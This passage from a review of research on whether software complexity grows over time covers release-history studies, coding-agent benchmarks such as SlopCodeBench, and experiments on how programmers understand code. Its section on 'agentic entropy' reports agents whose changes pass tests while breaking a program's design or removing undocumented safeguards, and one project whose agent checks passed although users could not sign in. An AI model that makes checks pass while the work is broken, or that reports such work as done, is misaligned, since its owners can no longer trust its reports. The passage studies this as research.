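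Something like this happened in Linux. Israeli and Feitelson found that the average complexity of its functions fell over the 14 years, mainly because developers added many small functions. They measured the whole source code. Much of it is device drivers and support for particular processors, and any one installation uses only a small part of these. Their finding contradicts the law if average complexity is the right measure, but it isn't evidence that the older code became simpler.

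An average can also hide extreme cases. Jbara, Matan and Feitelson, in *High-MCC Functions in the Linux Kernel*, found more than 800 Linux functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 50, the commonly recommended limit for a function. Over the years, 369 functions reached 100 or more. Mens warns that averages are unreliable for measures like this, where most values are low and a few are very high. He suggests using economists' indices of income inequality to measure how unevenly complexity is spread. But these indices give the same score to a program whose modules are all equally complex as to one whose modules are all equally simple.

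The largest study of web applications, Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou's *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (2016), used a different kind of average. It divided total cyclomatic complexity by lines of code in successive versions of 30 open-source projects, including WordPress and Drupal. Complexity per line fell in 12 projects, rose in 6, and showed no statistically clear trend in the other 12. They concluded that the law did not hold for these programs. They acknowledged that dividing by size might hide an increase in total complexity, but said they did it because the total would always go up. They chose the large projects after PHP developers recommended them as important and well made, so good maintenance may be more common in this sample than elsewhere.

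Whether a program's complexity appears to rise can depend on what the total is divided by. Neamtiu and colleagues studied 705 releases of nine open-source C programs, with a combined history of 108 years. Total cyclomatic complexity rose in all nine, but when they divided it by the number of possible pairs of modules, it rose in only three. Suh and Neamtiu had earlier studied seven of these programs in *Studying Software Evolution for Taming Software Complexity*. They divided complexity by lines of code, and it rose in six.

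| Program | Complexity per line of code | Complexity per pair of modules |
|---|---|---|
| Samba (file sharing) | Rises | Falls |
| BIND (internet names) | Rises | Falls |
| Vsftpd (file transfer) | Rises | Falls |
| Sendmail (email) | Rises | No clear trend |
| OpenSSH (secure login) | Rises | Rises |
| SQLite (database) | Rises | Rises |
| Quagga (network routing) | Falls | No clear trend |

Cyclomatic complexity measures what happens inside functions, so dividing it by the number of module pairs is hard to justify. A program with 100 modules has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. If every module contains 50 paths, the total doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 as the program grows, but complexity per pair drops from about 1 to about 0.5 even though no module has changed. Samba went from two modules (one pair) to 479 (114,481 pairs) while its code grew only about 190-fold, so a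 fall in its complexity per pair is very weak evidence about the code.

Lines of code are a more natural divisor, so the rise in six programs seems the more informative result. It suggests that the code came to contain more decisions per line as the programs grew. Suh and Neamtiu found a reason when they read the changes. Most changes modified existing functions to repair defects or add features, and these modifications usually added conditions, such as checks for errors. This is close to the process Lehman had in mind. However, the trends were loose in some programs, and seven programs are a small sample compared with the 30 PHP projects, where the same kind of measure fell more often than it rose.

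Neamtiu and colleagues also measured coupling, the extent to which modules refer to one another. Total coupling rose in all nine programs, while coupling as a share of the possible pairs fell in eight. The divisor makes more sense here, because it gives the proportion of possible connections that exist. But this proportion will fall in any growing program whose modules each depend on, say, five others, even though a maintainer still has five dependencies to check for every module. Neamtiu and colleagues concluded that the law was not confirmed for all their programs and needed a more precise definition. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou point out that an earlier paper by Neamtiu's group had confirmed it.

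Darcy and colleagues measured complexity in 108 fairly small SourceForge projects by multiplying coupling by a measure of how poorly the parts of each module belong together, instead of using cyclomatic complexity. Mens reports that complexity stayed level in 53 projects, rose in 38 and fell in 17. Of the 53 level projects, 43 had not grown either, so they may not have changed enough to test the law. Without those 43, complexity rose in 38 of 65 projects, a little under 60%. Eleven of the projects whose complexity fell were growing at the time. On this evidence, rising complexity is common in growing programs but has too many exceptions to be a strict law.

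The question of averages and totals came up again in a 2025 study with a much larger body of data. Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*, followed 95 Java projects through about 294,000 individual commits, or recorded sets of changes. They measured entropy, the term Lehman used in 1974, but in the sense that Claude Shannon gave it in the theory of communication:

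H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a given word's share of the text, and the sum runs over all the different words. Two equally common words give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Entropy is high when a file uses many different words about equally often and low when it repeats a few. Torres and colleagues also applied the formula to the grammatical structure of the code.

Total entropy rose in nearly all the projects. Entropy per file rose at first and then levelled off in 73 of them, kept rising in 21 and stayed almost constant in one. Torres and colleagues count this as support for the law of increasing complexity, partly because the levelling off usually came only after 30 to 50% of the project's history. They think it shows that developers had to work to control complexity. But one could use the per-file averages to argue that complexity stopped rising in about three quarters of the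 projects. Entropy in this sense also may not be what Lehman meant. He was thinking of disorder in a program's structure, whereas a file may have a varied vocabulary because it does many things in an orderly way. The correlation between entropy and cyclomatic complexity was weak, averaging about 0.1.

### Observed clean-up work

To find examples of clean-up work, Suh and Neamtiu looked for releases in which complexity fell. Such releases were fairly common when they measured complexity per line and much rarer when they measured total complexity. In SQLite, complexity per line fell in 73 of 169 releases, and total complexity fell in 18. In Sendmail, total complexity did not fall in any of 55 releases.

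They then read the code to see what the developers had done. Often the developers had moved repeated code into its own function or grouped related functions into a separate module. Less often they had rewritten a whole subsystem, which could reduce complexity a great deal. Suh and Neamtiu describe these changes as evidence that developers act to keep complexity down. But Neamtiu and colleagues, apparently referring to the same study, say that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity and that most reductions are a by-product of large redesigns.

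This method is only partly a fair test of the law. Suh and Neamtiu found most of their clean-up work by looking for falls in complexity, so they would have missed work that only kept complexity from rising. They also examined releases that the change logs described as clean-ups or restructurings. These releases are more useful for a test because they were identified independently of whether complexity fell.

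When developers do restructure a program, the effect can last. Mens describes a study by MacCormack and colleagues of the Mozilla web browser, in which a redesign reduced coupling. Coupling then stayed low as the browser grew. The law of increasing complexity predicts the initial drop, but it doesn't obviously predict that the drop would last. Either the developers kept cleaning up the code, or the new design made it easier to add code without increasing coupling, as Parnas said good design should.

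In other cases clean-up work seems to have moved complexity instead of removing it. Mens reports that Sangwan and colleagues tracked three Java projects and found that when developers simplified individual methods and classes, complexity shifted to the relations between packages (groups of classes). When they simplified the overall structure, it shifted back into the parts. Suh and Neamtiu noticed something similar on a smaller scale. If a programmer splits a long function into four short ones, each one has fewer paths and is easier to read, but the reader must now work out how the four fit together, so the whole system may be no easier to understand.

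Reorganising a program can shrink its average module even as the whole program grows, so tracking only module size can give a false impression of simplification. In Sendmail 8.12.0, for example, the developers added 60 modules to the existing 36. The average module shrank from 640 lines to 189, while the whole program grew from about 56,000 lines to 73,000.

Researchers also disagree about whether clean-up work lowers a kind of entropy based on how changes are spread across files. Torres and colleagues report that one team divided the history of four projects into blocks of 500 commits and found that it did. Another team used blocks of 100 commits and found the reverse.

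Terceiro and colleagues compared core developers with occasional contributors in projects from Gnome, a desktop environment for Linux. According to Mens, core developers added less structural complexity and removed more of it. Parnas and Naur would have predicted this, since core developers are more likely to know the design. Core developers may also get different work, such as tidying up what others have contributed.

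### Releases of coding-agent software

Programs for running AI coding agents have had hundreds of releases in less than a year. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five of them, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each is a harness, a program that passes instructions and earlier results to a language model and runs the commands the model generates. Four of the five had between 10 and 18 releases a week, while Microsoft's code editor VS Code had fewer than one a week in the same period.

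To find out what all these changes achieved, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code with the same language model. Each release attempted the same 50 programming tasks twice. The tasks came from a standard set of real bug reports, and an attempt counted as successful if the repaired program passed its tests.

The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, averaging 30.5%, with no significant trend. The text the model processed per task rose from about 391,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial instructions had grown by about 8%, and the model needed about 18% more exchanges to finish a task. These increases compounded because the harness resends the whole conversation at each exchange.

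Version 0.1.5, released one day after version 0.1.4, shows how this could happen. It solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, none of which measured token use.

This evidence about software evolution is unusual because it concerns the program's behavior rather than its code. The developers kept adding to the program, and it became more expensive to run without getting better at the task. That resembles the pattern Lehman feared. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues did not ask whether the developers found the code harder to change, and the developers were still changing it several times a week. The jump in cost in version 0.1.5 suggests that the developers failed to predict how a change would affect the whole system,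 though they may have expected the extra cost and accepted it.

### People and programs missing from the data

Most of these samples leave out programs that failed. Neamtiu and colleagues required at least five years of releases and recent active maintenance. Torres and colleagues required more than 1,000 commits, more than 1,000 users who had marked the project as a favourite, and a change within the last month. A program so tangled that its developers gave up could not have met these conditions, so the samples probably make rising complexity look rarer or less harmful than it is. Koch's sample did include abandoned projects, but we can't tell from a flat growth curve whether the developers found the code too hard to change or just lost interest.

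The samples also leave out most of the code that a modern program depends on. Programmers rely heavily on packages, ready-made components that other people maintain, and these packages rely on further packages. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, examined more than 830,000 packages for seven programming platforms and found that the number of indirect dependencies was high and increasing. Thousands of projects broke when a developer suddenly withdrew left-pad, a JavaScript package of a few lines. When developers replace some of a program's code with a package, the program can become simpler by every measure of its own code. But predicting what the program will do may then require knowledge of code that its developers have never read.

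Most importantly, these measures leave out the people who work on the program. Its cyclomatic complexity stays the same even if the entire team resigns. The compiler in Naur's example would probably have scored well when group B received it, but group B still did not know how to extend it properly.

Extensive changes to a complex function don't necessarily show that any developer could work on it. Jbara and colleagues found that developers had made extensive changes to some of the Linux functions with a complexity above 50, and took this as a sign that the developers were coping with the complexity. Those functions may be long lists of simple cases that anyone could follow. But the release history would look the same if the same few people had maintained them for years and knew them well, in which case a newcomer would struggle.

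## Experiments in which coding agents extend the same program repeatedly

Nobody can rerun the history of Linux from 1994 with a different design to see whether the code would have ended up simpler. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, make something like this possible on a small scale. Researchers can have an agent build a program through a series of changes, then start again with a different model or different instructions to test the effect of one condition at a time. This is rarely possible with a release history, because a company that cuts its clean-up budget may also be losing staff or rushing to meet a deadline.

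These experiments remove company politics but keep a form of staff turnover. Each change usually starts a new session with no memory of the previous one, so the agent knows only what is in the files, as if the whole team had been replaced after every release. Parnas and Naur would both expect programs to deteriorate under these conditions.

The experiments also leave out the pressure that Lehman thought drove evolution, since nobody uses the programs and the researchers decide the changes in advance. The runs are short too. In the main experiment described below, the model GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per change, or roughly half an hour per program. Runs of that length can show whether repeated changes concentrate complexity, but not what happens over thirty years as the business changes and the people who knew the reasons for the program's design retire.

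### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and the results here come from a version revised that spring, which covers 15 models. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and extends its own code. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program should do when run, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

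In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have a lot to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they gave each function a "mass":

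mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and the small ones 3 × √9 = 9 each, so erosion is 72/108, or about 0.67. Erosion is a share, so growth alone doesn't raise it. However, an agent can reduce it to zero by splitting the large function into three with complexities of 5, 5 and 4, which contain the same eleven decisions.

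Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with hand-written code that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

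The law of increasing complexity predicts this pattern when nobody does clean-up work, and agents given the basic instructions were not asked to do any. It is less clear that the programs became harder to change. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from start to finish, but later checkpoints also involve more code and may be inherently harder. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak correlation with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50).

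### The comparison with human-maintained code

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the latest versions of these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion grew about five times as fast between checkpoints in the agents' programs as between sampled commits in the human projects.

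The difference in levels is large, but the difference in speed is hard to interpret. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while the sampled commits may be years apart in a large old one. The human projects also had maintainers who could reject bad code, whereas nobody reviewed the agents' work. A fairer comparison would give human programmers the same 36 problems and instructions, with no memory of the previous step.

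Erosion rose in 103 (53%) of the 196 human-written projects for which Orlanski and colleagues report a trend. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human-written projects, not far below the agents' 75.5%. These results are broadly in line with the earlier studies of open-source software.

### Newer models and instructions to write cleaner code

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. A checkpoint counts only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. Snorkel AI, a company that funds the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes models released since then. The table shows some of the leaderboard's scores as of late 2026. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

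| Model and effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The newer models mostly write less verbose code than GPT-5.5, but they show little or no improvement on erosion. More effort helps but costs more. Opus 5.5 cost $0.99 per checkpoint at medium effort and $4.17 at extra high. The leaderboard gives averages over all checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code deteriorates more slowly.

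Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling three models to write better code. One set of instructions warned against oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. It lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The code started out cleaner but still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with. GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with these instructions, compared with 14.8% without them.

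In these experiments, cleaner code often means smaller functions. In a post about GPT-5.4, Orlanski compares two versions of a function that handles server requests. GPT-5.3 wrote it as one 164-line block, while GPT-5.4 used 49 lines and moved much of the work into named helper functions. He found GPT-5.4's style easier to read and maintain. The gain in readability is local, and erosion doesn't measure how easy the whole program is to understand.

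The effect of instructions may also depend on the program's architecture. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two architectures as agents repeatedly changed the programs and found that the wording of the instructions affected the structure of one more than the other. The erosion measure gave the opposite result from the study's main structural comparison, which is another reason not to rely on that measure alone.

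### Clean-up work by agents

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (November 2026), Chapados, Gagné and Dziri measured the code while the agent was working, whereas general instructions rely on the agent to notice when code is getting worse. After each turn in which the agent changed code, it received a list of any functions it had just edited that had a cyclomatic complexity above 6, with a request to simplify them. A control group received equally frequent reminders without measurements.

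They tested four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. With reminders alone, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. With the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. By this measure, continuous clean-up stopped complexity from building up.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from splitting functions. To check this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, in both groups. For three of the models, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion remained. The same three models still wrote code with 14 to 21% fewer branches in total, so some of the simplification was real. The programs did not pass significantly more hidden tests. The researchers expect simpler code to help over longer sequences of changes, and they think current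 benchmarks are too short to show it.

Agents can also refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Orlanski and colleagues cite a large experiment by Peitek, Hess and Apel in which language models repeatedly refactored code for readability, and the code converged on certain structures. This suggests that repeated refactoring needn't keep changing a program forever, but a maintained program also needs new features added between rounds of refactoring.

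In *Everything but the Software* (1 December 2026), Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin tested that combination. Three models built a small Python package for managing cases, one feature at a time. After ten features, they received a change request they had not seen before. In one of five conditions, the agent had a clean-up session after every feature, in which it could also add tests and leave a design note. The other four conditions were feature work alone, a longer session for each feature, a review that could not edit the code, and a session for repairing faults. Each model did 21 runs under each condition, for a total of 315.

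Clean-up did what it was meant to do to the structure. None of the 63 programs that received it ended with a function above a complexity of 10. But delivery cost 1.84 to 2.25 times as much as with feature work alone, and the final change request did not become consistently cheaper:

| Model | Cost of change request after feature work only | Cost after regular clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.1 credits | 12.1 credits |
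| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1 credits | 30.8 credits |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.3 credits | 38.5 credits |

This does not show that clean-up is a waste of money, because there was little to clean up. Even without it, only 0.3 to 3.4% of functions exceeded a complexity of 10. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had expected the programs to decay, but after ten features only one of the 315 had something broken that had previously worked. The experiment's rules probably helped, since agents had to undo unsuccessful changes and could not edit tests that had already been accepted into the project.

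An early test written by GPT-6.1 Sol allowed only a fixed list of operations in one part of the program. The ninth feature needed a new operation there, and in many runs the agent could not add it without breaking the test, which it was not allowed to change. This restriction was meant to preserve the program's behaviour, but it made the program harder to extend even though the code was not especially complex.

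Gemini's programs had a different problem. Outside contractors were supposed to have read-only access, and the code enforced this by blocking operations known to change data. The final request added new operations of that kind, and the code let contractors use them. Of Gemini's 21 cleaned-up programs, 8 handled the request correctly, compared with 6 after feature work alone and 16 after read-only reviews. The advantage of reviews could be partly luck, since this was one of many comparisons. But the fault shows that a program made of simple functions can still rest on an assumption that the next change will break. Cyclomatic complexity does not measure whether the designer anticipated new operations, as Parnas would have wanted.

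### Whether inherited code makes later changes harder

The most direct test is to compare how hard the same change is in programs with better and worse histories. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin describe one such test, SWE-Maintain, by Pan and colleagues. It uses 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the later tasks after either human developers or agents have written the code for the earlier ones. Inheriting agents' code lowered the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. The gap widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

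Bugs seem to explain much of this gap. When Pan and colleagues looked only at cases with no earlier bugs, the gap was 1.1 points and could easily have been due to chance. They selected these cases instead of repairing the code in randomly chosen ones, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of poor structure. Still, it suggests that over two or three changes, inherited errors matter more than inherited complexity.

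Structure may matter more in larger files. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) cites an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander on a 17,000-line file that an agent had written. After refactoring, an agent needed 83% less input text to make the same change. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that clean-up is worthwhile once an agent can no longer easily read everything it needs. Together, these experiments show that agents can keep functions small while a program grows, but not how large or old a program must be before the effort is worthwhile.

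### "Agentic entropy"

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (April 2026) argues that agents cause a kind of decay it calls "agentic entropy", in which each change works locally while the program as a whole drifts away from its intended design. In its main example, a user asks an agent to make a product catalogue faster. The design requires all database access to go through one module, but the agent puts a database query directly into the code that handles web requests. The catalogue gets faster and the tests pass, but a reviewer who sees only the changed lines may not notice that they break the design.

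The paper describes two further mechanisms. Agents may remove ugly code, such as a delay that prevents a rare timing fault, without knowing that it was there for a reason. They may also produce changes faster than people can review them, so reviewers start approving them without much thought. As reviewers lose track of the design, they become less able to notice later changes that depart from it.

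Servera Bondroit's own project may be an example. Agents completed 47 tasks in five days and their checks passed, but Servera Bondroit could not sign in to the application. This was one unfinished migration, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. *Beyond the 'Diff'* has no measurements of its own.

The claim that agents make programs decay faster could mean that each change does more damage, or that more damage builds up per month. The SlopCodeBench comparison with human projects offers some support for the first, with the problems already mentioned, but the 315-run study found very little damage. The second could be true even if agents were as careful as people, because they make so many more changes. It seems more likely to merit concern in practice, but it is mostly Lehman's law at a higher speed. The mechanisms are also familiar, since an agent that changes a program without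 knowing its design is performing what Parnas called "ignorant surgery".

### Disposable implementations

If agents can write programs cheaply, perhaps nobody needs to maintain them for long. In November 2026, Treude examined the proposal that owners should keep the requirements, tests and records of past decisions, and have agents write new code from these whenever something has to change. When this is routine, an implementation becomes "disposable", and tangled code would have no time to accumulate. In terms of Lehman's first law, agents would simply bring forward the point at which replacing a program costs less than changing it.

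Naur also recommended discarding old program text, but he wanted a new team of people to develop an understanding of the problem, which might not happen when an agent rewrites the code.

Treude illustrates the main difficulty by imagining a service that handles failed transactions. After an incident, someone adds a safeguard to the service's retry code, but nobody documents it or writes a test for it. Agents later generate a new version from the requirements and tests. It passes every check but lacks the safeguard, and the owners may not find out until the incident happens again.

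In Lehman's terms, the proposal treats an E-type program as if it were an S-type program with a complete specification. Owners could search the old code for undocumented safeguards before discarding it, but then they would again have to understand an old program.

Published examples are limited. In one that Treude describes, a team used agents to replace 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program. The team compared the old and new versions using tests that agents had written, after discarding a first set that turned out to check nothing. This was a single replacement, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a team replaced its code every month.

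In an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times from records of its purpose, design decisions and required behaviour. All three versions passed the 37 checks. The records, including the code for the checks, came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module. Someone has to keep those records correct as requirements change, and they may become tangled too.

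## Experiments on how programmers understand code

Since the 1970s, researchers have directly tested whether people understand code by asking them to read some and do a task such as answering questions about it, finding an error or making a change. The results are informative about short pieces of code, and they cast doubt on cyclomatic complexity and similar counts as measures of how hard code is to understand.

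### Models of comprehension

The program below is a Python version of a 15-line COBOL program from Pennington's experiments in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986). It reads a month's orders, one record per client, until it reaches a marker record numbered 999999.

```python
clients = 0
total = 0
inactive = 0
record = read(orders)
while record.id != 999999:
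    clients = clients + 1
    total = total + record.quantity
    if record.quantity == 0: inactive = inactive + 1
    record = read(orders)
active = clients - inactive
average_all = total / clients
average_active = total / active
print(average_active)
```

The program prints the average order among clients who ordered something. It also calculates an average over all clients, but does not print it.

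Ruven Brooks proposed that programmers read top-down. They guess what the program does from what they know of its subject, then look in the code for features that support the guess, which researchers call "beacons". Someone who knows that this program came from a sales department might expect an average order size, look for a sum and a division, and find `total / clients`. This kind of reading is fast, but a reader who stops at that expression might wrongly conclude that the program prints the average for all clients.

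Other researchers, including Pennington, think that understanding starts from the text. A bottom-up reader groups lines into chunks and then works out what the chunks do together. Here the first four lines set things up, the loop counts and adds, and the remaining lines calculate and print. The reader can work this out without knowing anything about sales, but won't learn why the company wanted to leave out clients who ordered nothing. Naur thought only the original team had that kind of knowledge.

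In practice programmers seem to combine top-down and bottom-up reading. Stanley Letovsky described them as opportunists who use whichever kind of clue is available, although Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) class his account as bottom-up in *Faster but Not Wiser*. Anneliese von Mayrhauser and A. Marie Vans later developed a model combining the two approaches. When von Mayrhauser and colleagues watched professionals extend existing software, the programmers kept moving between parts of the system and levels of detail. In the orders program, a top-down reader might notice the unexpected variable `inactive`, read the loop line by line to see what it counts, and revise the original guess.

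According to White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, small pieces of code encourage people to read line by line, while larger ones push them towards top-down reading. If so, experiments with short programs would understate the disadvantage of people who take over a large program without knowing the business it serves.

### Conventions and memory

Top-down reading works only if the code does what an experienced reader expects. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, argued that experts know many standard code fragments, called plans, and the conventions for combining them. The plan for keeping a running total, for example, has one line that sets the total to zero and another that adds each new value.

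They and their colleagues tested this by removing a line from a program and asking programmers to fill it in. According to Pennington, programmers supplied the line that the plan predicted, and they had more trouble understanding programs that disrupted a plan. When a program contained conflicting clues about which plan it followed, experts could resolve the conflict but novices could not.

For example, if someone swapped the names `average_active` and `average_all`, the program would print the same number and its cyclomatic complexity would not change, but a reader who trusted the names would misunderstand it. This supports part of Parnas's account of ageing, in which changes that break a program's rules leave later readers with exceptions to learn. The support is limited because a plan of two or three lines is much simpler than the design of a whole system.

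Pennington doubted that programmers grasp plans first. She tested 80 professional programmers, half in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, who averaged about ten years' experience. Each studied eight 15-line programs for four and a half minutes apiece, answered yes-or-no questions, and then said whether particular statements had been in the program.

People usually recognise an item faster just after seeing another item they remember together with it. If programmers remember code by plan, they should recognise `total = 0` faster after seeing `total = total + record.quantity`, which belongs to the same running total. If they remember it by order of execution, `record = read(orders)` should help more, because it belongs to the same set-up block. Pennington found that statements from the same block helped more, by about a tenth of a second on average and by nearly a quarter of a second among the programmers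 who understood the programs best.

Their answers to the questions fitted this. The examples below are adapted to the Python version, while the error rates cover all eight programs.

| Subject of question | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does `total` start at zero? | 15% |
| Order of events | Does the program count the last record in the file as a client? | 21% |
| Flow of data | Does the value of `clients` affect `average_active`? | 28% |
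| State of the program | Is `record.id` a known value when the program finishes? | 30% |
| Purpose | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so the programmers did fairly badly on questions about the code's purpose, even with only 15 lines to read. They understood what the individual steps did better than what the steps were for. This is a small-scale version of the gap between being able to read each part of a program and understanding the whole system.

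Pennington then invited back the 40 programmers with the highest and lowest scores. They studied a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in industrial buildings. After 45 minutes, the better group got about 40% of the questions wrong and the weaker group about 60%, after she corrected for lucky guesses. In their written summaries, 57% of statements described procedures and only 13% described what the program was for.

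The programmers then spent up to 30 minutes changing the program. Afterwards they made fewer errors about purpose and the flow of data, but more about the order of events. The shift was larger among those Pennington had asked to think aloud, so she attributed it to the task more than to the extra time. Working on a program may therefore teach people things they don't learn from reading it, which is close to what Naur believed.

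The high error rates need careful interpretation because the programmers had to answer from memory, while at work they would have had the code in front of them. Pennington thought the errors would be worrying if the programmers were also confident in their answers. She did not measure confidence, but she had the impression that some of those who thought aloud were confident in wrong answers.

Brain imaging has so far added less than one might hope, and Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, still described its results as initial findings. Janet Siegmund and colleagues ran the first experiment in which people had to understand code inside an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Seventeen participants worked out what short pieces of code did and, for comparison, looked for syntax errors. Understanding the code activated five regions that researchers associate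 with working memory, attention and language. The role of language is disputed, for example in *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023). Norman Peitek and colleagues later combined scanning with eye tracking, which can show what a person was looking at when brain activity changed. A scan can suggest which mental resources a task uses, but researchers still have to question participants to find out whether they understood the code correctly.

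### Whether metrics predict difficulty

Mens states the usual assumption behind counts of complexity, that higher cyclomatic complexity makes code harder for a developer to understand and modify. Researchers can test this by measuring both the code and how well people understand it.

In one of the broadest tests, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 metrics with how well 63 developers understood pieces of code, measured by how long they took and how many questions they answered correctly. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) reports that none of the metrics correlated significantly with measured understanding. Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and found a small correlation. In a separate experiment, graduate students did maintenance tasks, and the researchers again found no correlation between code measures and comprehension.

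A newer metric, cognitive complexity, was meant to improve on cyclomatic complexity. It adds more for a decision that sits inside another decision or a loop. The delivery-fee function from earlier has two "if" statements, one after the other, and each adds 1, for a score of 2. The orders program has a loop, which adds 1, and an "if" inside the loop, which adds 2, for a score of 3. Cyclomatic complexity is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the extra work of keeping the loop in mind while working out the "if".

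*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder. Results were mixed for the correctness of their answers and for physiological measures such as brain activity.

The correlation with time can help a manager estimate how long a code review will take. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because someone may take longer over a complicated function and still understand it. Ratings can be biased. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* showed people a supposed measure of how comprehensible some code was, which strongly influenced their own ratings but did not seem to affect how well they answered questions about the code.

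More recent work has found much the same. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) describes the known correlations as small and cites evidence that McCabe's metric is ineffective for measuring understandability. It also describes models by Luigi Lavazza and colleagues that predict comprehension time from code metrics with an average error of about 30%. The paper itself addresses a simpler problem, predicting which of two pieces of code people will find easier to understand.

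These experiments used fairly short, self-contained code, so they don't show that structure is irrelevant. A Linux function with a complexity above 100 might well be hard to understand for reasons that such code doesn't reveal. Structure between modules may also matter more than structure inside them. Mens describes an experiment by Darcy and colleagues in which experienced professionals modified programs. When modules depended heavily on one another, the work took less effort if the parts of each module belonged closely together. Neither property alone was enough to explain the effort. Mens also cites studies that link higher complexity to more maintenance work and more bugs.

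Release histories can test the law of increasing complexity as a claim about the structure of code, but they provide very little evidence about whether people can still understand the program, which is the part of the law that matters most here. The average complexity of Linux functions fell and the complexity per line of Samba rose, but neither change establishes whether the program became easier or harder to understand.

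### Code written with AI help

Researchers rarely test whether people understand code they have written, perhaps because it seems obvious that they do. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked through a review of 95 comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on their own code. The question is more pressing now that AI tools let someone produce a working program without writing it.

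Oertel and colleagues analysed results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with the help of an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third task without solving it. One task was to calculate an invoice from the customer type and order size. The solutions had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then planted four errors in each person's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants, who had not been warned, to find them.

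| Code | Errors found | Average search time | Found errors that people said they spotted from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Written with AI help | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
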